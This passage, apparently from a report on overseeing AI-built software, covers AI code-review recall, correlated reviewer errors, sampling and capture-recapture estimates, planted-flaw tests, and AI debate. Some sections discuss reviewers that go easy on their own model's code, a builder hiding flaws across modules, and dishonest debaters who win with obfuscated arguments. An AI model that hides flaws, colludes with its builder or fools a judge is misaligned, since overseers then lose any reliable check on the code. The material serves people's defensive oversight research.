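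In actual use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. This is only a rough measure of accuracy, because an author may ignore a correct comment or make a harmless change to satisfy a mistaken one. It also doesn't cover the 64% of Codex's pull requests that received no comment.

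To measure how much computation a review needs, the OpenAI team also gave GPT-5.1-Codex varying token budgets to review code with known flaws. Even with a small fraction of the tokens the builder used, it found a large share of the serious flaws, and a larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. But as the budget shrank, the share of flaws it found fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

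This test included only flaws that an earlier AI reviewer had pointed out and people had confirmed. Suppose code has 200 serious flaws, of which 100 are in the test set. A reviewer that finds 90 of those and none of the others scores 90%, although it has found only 45% of the flaws. Flaws that AI reviewers tend to overlook are the least likely to be in such a test set. And if a reviewer reports a new flaw, the test cannot show whether the report is right.

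In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that its weekly pull requests had more than doubled since the fourth quarter of 2025, and recommended giving the reviewer rules specific to each repository. A blog article, *Custom Code Review Rules in AGENTS.md* (2026), reports that OpenAI found a leading model caught 58% of the project-specific problems that experienced reviewers catch without such rules, and 98% with them. The overseer should not leave these rules, or other instruction files, to the builder.

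### Missed flaws and false alarms

A reviewer that reports every suspicion will find more flaws but waste more of people's time. Trębacz's test of whether a comment is worth making can be written as a formula:

```
  P(correct) × cost saved
− cost of checking the comment
− P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

Suppose a flaw would cost $500 if it went unnoticed, checking a comment takes $50 of an engineer's time, and acting on a false alarm costs another $100. A comment with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.6 × $500 − $50 − 0.4 × $100, or $210. The value falls to zero at a 25% chance, so the reviewer should not report anything less likely than that. If the flaw would expose customer data and cost $50,000, a comment is worth making even with a 0.3% chance of being right.

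OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that is often wrong. This makes sense for everyday changes, but an overseer deciding whether to accept a whole system may want higher recall even if it brings more false alarms, at least for the most dangerous kinds of flaw. Developers can adjust the balance through their instructions to the reviewer. OpenAI uses a more sensitive checker to grade code while training its models, because false alarms do not interrupt anyone then.

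An AI reviewer can miss most flaws even if most of its comments are useful. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known defect. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found only 8.1% of the defects, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. The best systems found about a third. The tests used older models, such as GPT-5.2, so the exact figures are out of date, but a team that judges its reviewer by how helpful the comments seem could still overestimate how many defects it finds.

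### Independent tests

Newer models do much better at reviewing individual changes. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pull requests, each with a bug that people had confirmed, from 98 open-source projects. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, at about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, identified 47.7%.

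Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the code was merged. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. People and the model together would have caught 82.1% of all the bugs, but this figure depends on the researchers' decision to draw half the bugs from human reviews.

On 800 pull requests from two large private repositories, the agents' performance dropped by as much as 25.5%. Fewer of these bugs were visible in the change itself, but that explained only about a fifth of the drop. Much of the rest may have happened because the models lacked knowledge of the project, which is also likely to be a problem with a large system that an AI has just built.

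The agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%, so few of their failures came from looking in the wrong place. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code.

Approval from an AI reviewer is weak evidence that a change is correct. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All the changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but stricter checks showed that 55 were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no model at any setting accepted a smaller share.

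Across all models and settings, the reviewers approved 91% of the correct changes and 59% of the wrong ones. An approval therefore multiplied the odds that a change was correct by only about 1.6. If five out of six changes are correct to begin with, approval raises the probability that a given one is correct from 83% to 89%. The hypothetical check in the earlier discussion of Aksu's work multiplied the odds by 19.

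Shen and colleagues may be too hard on the reviewers, because it is debatable whether 32 of the 55 wrong changes broke any requirement the reviewers had been given. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that makes a tool for this kind of review. Still, Trębacz has already noticed people relying on AI review as if it verified their code.

### Reviewing a whole repository

In these tests, the reviewer examined a particular change. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) instead asked agents to find bugs anywhere in a finished project. They took 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025, about 1.1 million lines in total, and listed 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months.

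Agents that tried to review a whole project in one session found less than 1% of these bugs and reported fewer than 100 problems across all 20 projects. Paina and colleagues then divided the files into 740 small sets and started a separate session for each, adding a description of the project and excerpts from related code elsewhere. This raised recall about tenfold. The highest recall was 20.8%, from GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, which cost $1,185 for all the projects. Stronger models have come out since then.

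Fewer than 9% of the agents' reports matched a bug on the list, but most of the others described real bugs that the maintainers had not fixed. A panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of the unmatched reports, and mostly agreed with a person who graded some of them separately.

The agents reported a different mix of bugs from the ones the maintainers fixed. Wrong calculations and comparisons made up about 19% of the agents' reports but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Missing code for a kind of input that the program should support made up 8% of the reports and 18% of the fixes. The agents may find it easier to notice a faulty line than a missing one. They also mostly read code, while some of the bugs the maintainers fixed appear only when somebody runs the program in a particular environment or looks at its output.

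At the same rate, reviewing the million-line codebase would cost about $1,000 and produce about 7,300 reports. If an engineer needs ten minutes to check each report, checking them all would take about 1,200 hours, nearly half the time needed to read every module once.

### Checking the reports before people see them

Mathematicians face a similar problem, since AI systems now produce more proposed solutions than experts can check. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, describe a way to filter out the bad ones:

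1. A model divides a solution into two parts, then divides each part again if it is long enough. This gives up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole solution, its halves and its quarters.
2. For each piece, a model lists possible errors. It can see the rest of the solution while it does so.
3. A model acting as validator judges each proposed error 16 times, deciding whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to make the solution invalid.
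4. The system rejects the solution if enough of the judgements on any one error call it serious. Experts review only the solutions that remain.

The method is "one-sided" because it strictly limits one type of mistake, rejecting a valid solution, and then rejects as many invalid ones as possible. Valid solutions to hard problems are rare, so losing one is a serious mistake.

The table shows how many invalid solutions the system rejected when it could reject at most 5% of the valid ones. The comparison method used the same model, gpt-oss-120b, to judge each whole solution 16 times.

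| Problems | Judging whole solutions | Proposing and validating errors | With a specially trained validator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, experts had 46% fewer invalid solutions to review, and 57% fewer with the trained validator. If one in ten solutions were valid, then with the Putnam figures, experts would read 6.8 solutions for every valid one they found when the model judged whole solutions, and 3.8 when it proposed and validated errors. These numbers are best cases for both methods, because Nie and colleagues chose the cut-off for rejection using the same solutions they tested.

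The method works because judging a specific alleged error is easier than deciding whether a whole solution is sound. Nie and colleagues measured how well the same model told good from bad in each task, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for individual alleged errors.

They also used stronger models to review 11 mathematical papers from OpenAI and found mistakes in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main results still held after corrections.

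For software, the priorities are usually reversed, because accepting a dangerous flaw is worse than rechecking a sound module. An overseer would therefore limit the share of real flaws that the validator may dismiss, then remove as many false reports as possible. Models could propose flaws in functions, modules and flows, and the validator could try to confirm each by writing a test that makes the program fail. Engineers would then read only the reports that the validator did not dismiss. But the validator cannot catch a flaw that no model proposed.

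### Reviewers that miss the same flaws

One way to find more flaws is to add a second reviewer. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, only 4% of flaws get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same flaws, 20% get past both and the second reviewer adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that gets past both is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses.

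| Correlation (ρ) | Flaws that both miss |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.21 | 7.4% |
| 0.56 | 13.0% |
| 1 | 20% |

The two middle values come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which models chose the better of two answers. The average correlation between errors was 0.21 among ten judges based on small open-weight models and 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, even though each of these three was right 91% to 93% of the time. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

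Choosing models from different companies did not help much in this test. Leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, but in that study models from the same developer were more alike.

Paina and colleagues found a similar pattern when models searched for bugs in code rather than judging answers. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times on the same projects. When all nine runs had found a bug, other models found it 87% of the time, and when none had, 5% of the time. If the models had picked bugs at random within each type, these figures would have been between 12% and 17%. Some bugs are harder to find than others, so some correlation will remain however different the reviewers are.

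The material under review can also mislead every reviewer in the same way. One of Yang and colleagues' tasks was a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers. A comment in the code and the description of the change both explained what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model accepted the code. Removing the builder's comments before a second model reads the code, as suggested earlier, would help here too.

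### What a second review adds

Several methods can make a second review less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. Yang and colleagues compared some of them using GPT-5.6 Sol on their open-source tasks. The table averages their results for bugs that people caught before and after merging.

| Method | Bugs found in the first five comments | Cost per review |
|---|---:|---:|
| One ordinary review | 57.3% | $1.77 |
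| One review with instructions to be comprehensive | 62.7% | $1.59 |
| Three reviews by the same model, combined | 60.8% | $6.31 |
| Three reviews by different models, combined | 59.8% | $6.24 |
| Five reviews by the same model, combined | 62.0% | $9.77 |

Changing the instructions helped more than adding reviewers and cost far less. The standard instructions told the model to report only important problems, so it was probably leaving out real bugs. Claude Opus 5 already reported about twice as many problems by default, and the new instructions did not improve its results.

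Having a model review its own work in a new session seems to make little difference. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 AI-written pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors. The model that wrote them scored 28.6% on a combined measure of precision and recall when it reviewed them in a new session, and 27.1% when it reviewed them in the original conversation. This difference could easily be due to chance.

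Adding a different model helped more in Song's experiment. One review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from its being a different model.

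Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* that the reviewer's strength matters. They had one model write solutions to 116 programming problems and another correct them without running the code.

| Author of the solution | Before review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
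| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own solutions but made Claude's worse, because it replaced some correct programs with faulty ones. A weaker reviewer is safer if it can only report problems and someone else decides whether to change the code.

These results suggest using the strongest available reviewer first and then giving the next one a different task, instead of asking several models for the same general review. One review might examine each module, another follow flows, and a third compare the units that different modules use. The narrow questions in Winninger's study of coding constraints are a small example. In an encouraging case from mathematics, Nie and colleagues' method found a mistake in a number theory paper that human reviewers and 12 rounds of ordinary AI review had missed.

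Running the program may add the most independent evidence, because the result does not depend on how a model interprets the code. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 5 found a problem that other models missed. It installed the necessary tools and built part of the project, which proved that the finished package lacked a file it needed.

### When the reviewer has the builder's incentives

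Reviewers can also miss flaws because they gain from approving the work. If training rewards a builder whenever a reviewer approves its code, that training will favour any code that gets approved, including code with flaws the reviewer cannot see. Similarly, a reviewer whose training rewards finishing projects quickly may learn to raise fewer objections. Neither model needs to plan this, and using models from two different companies does not prevent it if both have learned to value finishing a task over doing it soundly.

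OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it, so Trębacz and her colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks. They compare how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in Codex's code and in people's code, and have so far found it similarly effective on both. They acknowledge that this measure is indirect, since models and people write different kinds of code.

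If the reviewer makes fewer comments on AI-written code, the builder might be writing better code or just code that the reviewer accepts. The overseer can tell which by tracking bugs that appear later in approved code. If comments become rarer but later bugs do not, the review is getting weaker.

A more direct test is to give the reviewer the same flawed code several times and change only the stated author. If it reports fewer flaws when its own model is named as the author, it is being lenient toward that model's work. People or an unrelated model can also inspect a random sample of the modules the reviewer approved.

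When overseers find a flaw that the reviewer didn't report, they can ask it about that line. A reviewer that immediately recognises the problem may have noticed it earlier and kept quiet, but it may also be honest, since Nie and colleagues showed that models can confirm an error much more easily than they can discover one. To distinguish the two, overseers should ask the same question about flaws the reviewer missed in human-written code. If the reviewer recognises flaws equally well in both kinds of code once someone points them out, but misses far more of them in its own model's code, incentives are a more likely explanation than ability.

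## Estimating what the review missed

Reviewers, whether people or models, leave some modules unread and overlook flaws in those they read. An overseer who must accept or reject the whole artefact needs a rough estimate of how many flaws remain.

### What a clean random sample proves

Suppose the overseer of the million-line codebase picks 60 of its 2,000 modules at random. People spend 75 hours reading them closely and find no serious flaw. If a share *p* of all modules had a serious flaw, the chance of picking *n* sound ones in a row would be about (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

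```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n        (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For a sample of 60 modules, it gives a 95% upper bound of 3/60, or 5%, which is about 100 of the 2,000 modules. The true number may well be zero, but if it were more than 100, a sample of 60 would be clean less than one time in 20.

The percentage depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the codebase. Sixty clean modules sampled from a codebase of 20,000 would also give a bound of 5%, which would allow up to 1,000 flawed modules.

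The same sample says very little about rare flaws.

| Flawed modules among the 2,000 | Chance that a sample of 60 includes one | Modules to read for a 95% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 96% | About 60 |
| 10 | 26% | About 520 |
| 1 | 3% | 1,900 |

If a single module could expose every customer's data, the overseer would have to read nearly everything to be confident of finding that module. An overseer worried about a single flaw that serious therefore needs another method.

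The calculation also assumes that readers notice every serious flaw. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 10%, or 200 modules. In the experiment on working memory described earlier, reviewers found 35% of the defects in the larger changes. At that rate, nearly 290 modules could be flawed even if readers found no serious flaws in 60.

### Giving some modules better odds

The overseer can learn more from reading 60 modules by using *stratified* sampling, which means dividing the modules into groups, deciding how many to read from each, and picking at random within each group. Suppose 200 modules handle money, customer data or access rights, and the other 1,800 do not. The table compares a stratified sample from these two groups with a simple random sample, assuming that readers would notice any flaw in the modules they read, and that they find none.

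| Design | Risky modules read | Upper bound for risky modules | Ordinary modules read | Upper bound for ordinary modules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple random (typical result) | 6 | 39% | 54 | 5.4% |
| Stratified | 30 | 9.5% | 30 | 9.5% |

The stratified sample shows much more about the risky modules and somewhat less about the rest. It raises the chance of reading a single fatal module from 3% to 15% if that module is in the risky group, but lowers the chance to 1.7% otherwise.

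When readers find flaws, the overseer has to allow for the modules' different chances of selection by counting each flawed module as one divided by its chance. Suppose the readers find three flawed modules in the risky group, where each module had a 15% chance of selection, and one in the ordinary group, where each had a 1 in 60 chance. The three risky modules stand for 20 flawed modules and the ordinary one stands for 60, so the estimate is 80. Three-quarters of that comes from a single discovery. If the sample had included no flawed ordinary modules, the estimate would have been 20, and if it had included two, 140.

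*Risk-weighted* sampling goes further and sets each module's chance of selection according to a risk score. This uses more of the overseer's knowledge, but it makes the problem of single discoveries worse if the scores are wrong, because a flaw found in a module with a very low score has enormous weight in the estimate. Giving every module a minimum chance of selection limits that weight.

None of these calculations applies to modules that the overseer picked simply because they looked dangerous. If those modules turn out to be clean, the overseer learns about the others only to the extent that the danger ranking was right.

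### Why random checks work for some proofs

Random checking can catch a single error if someone first rewrites the material so that any error affects most of it. Suppose someone stores the numbers 7 and 3 as the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* by listing *y* for every whole number *x* from 1 to 1,000. Two different lines cross at most once, so changing either number, or both, changes at least 999 of the 1,000 values. Comparing one randomly chosen value with the original will almost certainly reveal the change.

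*Probabilistically checkable proofs* use more elaborate encodings of this kind. The PCP theorem, proved in the early 1990s, shows that any formal proof can be rewritten in a form that a computer can check by reading a few characters chosen at random. The rewritten proof is longer, but its length is at most a fixed power of the original length. The number of characters the computer reads stays the same however long the proof is. The computer always accepts a correct proof, and if the statement is false, it rejects any supposed proof at least 99% of the time.

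Ordinary code lacks this property, because changing one line leaves the other 999,999 unchanged. An overseer cannot get the property by asking for the code in a different format, because the rewriting starts from a complete formal proof. Anyone who has such a proof can usually have a proof assistant check all of it.

### Estimating from the overlap between reviewers

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *Capture-recapture* applies the same reasoning to flaws. Suppose two people review the same modules separately. One finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, which suggests that the second reviewer finds about half of all flaws. If 30 is half, there are 60 in total:

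```
estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60
found so far    = 40 + 30 − 20 = 50
estimated left  = 60 − 50      = 10
```

Basin proposed using two software testers in this way in 1973, and Eick and colleagues brought the method to software inspections in 1992. They applied it to 13 review sessions in which nobody knew the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but this is weak evidence because they wouldn't have known about defects they had all missed.

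Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) ran a better test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. They used records of NASA professionals inspecting requirements documents that each had 15 to 29 known defects, and combined individual results to simulate teams of two to six inspectors. The six formulas they tried generally underestimated the number of defects. With fewer than four inspectors, none was accurate enough to rely on, and the best one for three inspectors was typically 27% too low. The researchers recommended a formula that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

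An error of 27% in the estimated total can mean a much larger error in the estimate of what remains. If a document has 100 defects and inspectors have found 60, an estimate of 73 defects in total implies that 13 are left, when the real number is 40.

The estimates come out low because reviewers tend to find the same easy flaws. Take the reviewers who found 40 and 30 flaws, and suppose that 16 of the 20 they share were so obvious that anyone would have seen them. Those 16 are no guide to how good the reviewers are at finding the rest. Among the harder flaws, one reviewer found 24, the other found 14, and only 4 were the same. That gives an estimate of 24 × 14 ÷ 4, or 84 hard flaws, and 100 in total. The reviewers found 50 of these, so 50 are left instead of 10, and the original three counts are equally consistent with either number.

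Sorting flaws into groups and estimating each group separately can help. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam improved their estimates by grouping defects according to how many inspectors had found them. But reviewers find few of the same hard flaws, so one more in common can change the estimate for a hard group a great deal. If the two reviewers had found five hard flaws in common instead of four, the estimate for that group would have fallen from 84 to about 67.

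Mistakes in matching or checking reports push the estimate up instead. If the reviewers describe five of their 20 shared flaws so differently that nobody recognises them as the same, the overlap drops to 15 and the estimate rises from 60 to 80. False alarms also raise the estimate, since no one else is likely to repeat them. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) show this in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, which counts where files in the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis use results from other files. They compared a complete list from the compiled code with a simple text search of 1,000 random modules. About 18% of the search's matches were false, and combining the two lists gave an estimate 22% above the true number. When one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true number divided by the other list's precision (here about 0.82). An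 overseer should therefore confirm reports before counting them.

### Repeated AI reviews

AI reviewers make capture-recapture easy, since a model can review the same code ten times. But repeated runs of one model tend to fail in the same ways, so they are poor substitutes for independent reviewers. In Paina and colleagues' study of whole repositories, the findings of GPT-5.6 Luna runs typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the bugs that maintainers fixed, even among bugs of the same type.

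Ten of those runs produced 7,472 distinct reports, nearly 1,800 of which first appeared in the last five runs. With so many new reports still appearing, it was not believable that the search was almost finished, yet a formula that assumes every report is equally likely to turn up put the total at only 7,577. The formula that fitted the data describes a core of reports that most runs repeat, plus an endless supply of rare ones. Any codebase has a finite number of bugs, so an endless supply of reports would have to consist more and more of false alarms.

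Even a good estimate from repeated runs covers only what the method can find. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical AI scans of Pillow, an image-processing library. Together they flagged 243 places in the code, but only 56 came up in every scan. The paper estimates that such scans could flag 302 places in total, and notes that this is not an estimate of how many vulnerabilities exist. The scanned version of Pillow had 21 vulnerabilities that became public later. A filtering step had removed 16 of them before the model looked at anything, so more scans would not have found them.

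A second source of evidence helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to count actions by AI agents that were missing from every log. In the main experiment, two logs lost records during the same outage. Estimates from those logs were too low by 54 actions on average, and their 95% intervals contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, excluding 23 runs with technical faults. When Theodoro added a different kind of record, the final state of the data the agents had changed, the intervals contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. In related simulations, the estimates were sometimes badly wrong while their intervals stayed narrow, so the error could not be seen from the output. For code, this suggests comparing a reading of the modules with something like a programme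 of tests, and asking beforehand what both would miss.

### The chance that a user meets a new flaw

Sometimes the number of remaining flaws matters less than how often people will run into them. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes a simple way to estimate this from trials with real users, which is to divide the number of defects reported exactly once by the total number of reports. If users of a trial version send in 500 reports and 10 defects appear only once, the estimated chance that the next report will concern a defect nobody has seen is 10 ÷ 500, or 2%. If new defects are still turning up one at a time, there are probably more that nobody has reported.

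The paper calls this estimate an upper bound, but that holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in 57% of trials. An overseer who wants 95% confidence needs a wider margin.

This estimate gives a broken sign-in page more weight than ten faults in an obscure menu, which is appropriate for everyday reliability. It is much less useful for security, because an attacker will look for flaws that ordinary users never encounter.

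### Planting flaws to test the reviewer

A more direct way to estimate what reviewers miss is to plant flaws and count how many they find. Mills suggested this for software in 1972. Suppose the overseer plants 50 flaws in a copy of some modules, and a reviewer finds 35 of them along with 28 real ones. The reviewer's recall is 35 ÷ 50, or 70%. If recall is the same for real flaws, the modules contain 28 ÷ 0.7, or 40, real flaws, and the reviewer missed 12. With only 50 planted flaws, recall could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%, so the reviewer may have missed between about 7 and 22 real flaws.

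*Mutation testing* uses the same idea to evaluate a program's tests. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. In the invoice clean-up shown earlier, a mutant might replace `invoice.date < cutoff` with `invoice.date <= cutoff`. If the tests still pass, none of them checks how the program handles an invoice dated exactly at the cutoff. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system that writes new tests to catch such mutants. About half of its tests ran no new lines of code but caught faults that every existing test had missed, because the existing tests ran the faulty lines without properly checking the results.

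Some changes make no difference to what the program does. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) cites estimates that this is true of 5% to 20% of mutants. The overseer has to leave these out, or a perfect reviewer would appear to miss them.

The estimate of 12 remaining flaws depends on planted flaws being as hard to find as real ones. As Briand and colleagues recount, Musa and others argued in the 1980s that planted flaws are much easier to find. If the reviewer finds 70% of planted flaws but only 35% of real ones, the 28 real flaws found imply a total of 80, of which 52 remain.

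*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) sets out two old assumptions behind the use of small artificial changes. One is that competent programmers write code that is nearly right, so real faults are small too. The other is that tests which catch simple faults will also catch most complicated ones. The evidence is fairly good for ordinary software. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) considers mutants a valid substitute for real faults in many settings, but adds that standard mutants may include too many simple arithmetic or logic errors. Language models can produce more realistic ones. According to research cited in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, their mutants score 1.8 times as high as rule-based ones on a measure of how well mutants stand in for real faults.

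For AI-written code, the evidence is much weaker. A coding model may write excellent individual lines but omit a whole case, which is more than a small slip in nearly correct code. AI reviewers also tend to report faulty calculations more readily than missing code. In Paina and colleagues' study, missing entries in lookup tables made up 5.1% of the bugs that maintainers fixed but only 0.7% of the agents' reports. Standard mutants would therefore test AI reviewers mainly on the kinds of faults they find best, and would probably make their recall look higher than it is.

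To correct for this, the overseer should plant omissions as well as errors, for example by deleting a permission check or a table entry. Even better, the overseer can put back real flaws that the same AI builder made and somebody has since fixed. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) describes how to check whether an artificial flaw resembles a real one by seeing whether the tests that expose the real flaw also expose the artificial one.

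Known real flaws are also a biased sample, because someone had to find them first. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) used vulnerabilities found by outside researchers working for rewards, hired attackers and a company's own engineers, and acknowledges that each source tends to turn up particular kinds. This bias can greatly affect measured recall. Claude Opus 5, for instance, did much better on bugs that human reviewers had caught than on those they had missed.

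The number of planted flaws in each file also affects the estimate. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, found 91% of vulnerabilities when each C file contained one, but 39% when each contained nine. Models seem to stop after reporting a few. An overseer who plants flaws densely to save money may underestimate how well the reviewer does on normal code.

Planting flaws has become cheap enough to do often. *WitnessGym* (2026) automatically built 1,300 test cases by planting bugs in six real Java projects, at a total cost of $16,500, or about $13 each. The reviewer must not know which flaws were planted, and the overseer should keep the planted flaws in a separate copy of the artefact so that none ends up in the finished product.

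A reviewer's score on accidental flaws is weak evidence of how well it finds flaws that a builder has tried to hide. To measure how well it finds hidden flaws, the overseer can ask another capable AI system to plant flaws that are as hard to notice as possible, including flaws split between modules. The reviewer's recall on these planted flaws applies to the builder's hidden flaws only if the other system is about as good at hiding flaws as the builder.

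## Disputes in which nobody can locate the flaw

An estimate of how many flaws remain does not show whether a particular claim about the system is true. If the builder claims that no customer can see another's data and a reviewer doubts it, the overseer has to decide who is right, usually without being able to follow the whole argument. Researchers have studied such disputes between AI systems since 2018, and now know fairly precisely which ones a judge with limited capacity can settle.

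### Splitting a claim until someone can judge it

*Factored cognition* is the idea that a group can solve a problem too large for any of its members by dividing it into small questions, each of which one person can answer without seeing the rest. OpenAI applied it to summarising books. In 2020 the research organisation Ought tried it on arguments about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Participants exposed some invalid arguments by noticing implausible steps, but they often disagreed about which steps were valid, even though each argument had only a few steps.

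Checking every step of a very long argument is too much work even for a large group. *Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, tries to avoid this by adding an opponent:

1. One AI system makes a claim and splits it into subclaims that together support it.
2. Another AI system picks the subclaim it thinks is false.
3. The first system splits that subclaim in turn, and they continue until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to decide.

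*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from code review. The reviewer claims a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the builder traces the calculation to show the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, which calls a library function. The builder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can quickly check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

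An argument with *d* levels, in which each claim rests on *q* subclaims, ends in *q*^*d* small claims, but the judge sees only the path to one of them. For the million-line codebase, five levels with ten subclaims per claim would give 100,000 small claims, each covering ten lines of code. The judge would see five lists of ten subclaims and then decide one question about ten lines.

Debate works only if the opponent knows which subclaim to challenge. If just one of the 100,000 small claims is false and the opponent guesses at every level, the debate reaches it one time in 100,000. The 2018 proof that debate works assumed that both systems had unlimited computing power, so the opponent could always find the false subclaim.

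### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debates about physics problems, with people in all the roles. To make sure the problems were too hard for the judges, they chose judges who passed a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

Dishonest debaters soon found ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Under the new rules, the opponent could question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. (Since nobody can copy a person, a teammate who had seen only the debate up to that point answered instead.)

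They found no remedy for what they called *obfuscated arguments*. These are long arguments for a false conclusion that contain very few flaws, so even a debater who knows the conclusion is false cannot say where the argument goes wrong.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers chose because it is extremely hard to factor. A standard test shows that it is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime can pick a suitable number X and make two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each claim into smaller ranges for as long as the debate continues.

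The same trick works for any false statement *F*. The debater chooses a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims:

- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

A debater can split a false claim *F* into two claims, "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false. If *A* is true, the second claim is false because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true because formal logic treats any "if" statement with a false condition as true. The debater can split both claims again in a similar way, which gives four claims, only one of them false. After 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 claims, and still only one is false.

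Barnes and Christiano did not think the factoring example would cause real trouble, because an argument that lists ranges of numbers looks very different from an honest one. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. In a problem about a ball attached to a pole, the honest debater doubted each part of the opposing argument about equally, like someone who knew only that the conclusion was wrong. Honest arguments could be just as unwieldy. One about icebergs had more than 20 claims by the time a single branch reached something simple enough to judge. The honest debater would probably have lost on one of those claims because they lacked a suitable quotation from Wikipedia.

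### Why honest and dishonest critics sound alike

Suppose the builder presents an argument with 100,000 steps, and the critic replies, "There is a flaw, but I can't tell you where." An honest critic of a flawed argument may be unable to say more, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound one. Checking 100 steps at random would hardly help the judge tell the two apart, because a sample that small nearly always misses a single flaw.

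When the critic cannot locate a flaw, a judge who always sides with the builder will accept obfuscated arguments, and one who always sides with the critic will reject sound arguments too. The critic may have good reasons for doubt that are hard to convey, such as having seen many similar designs fail. Barnes thinks debate is probably poorly suited to knowledge that comes from recognising patterns rather than reasoning step by step.

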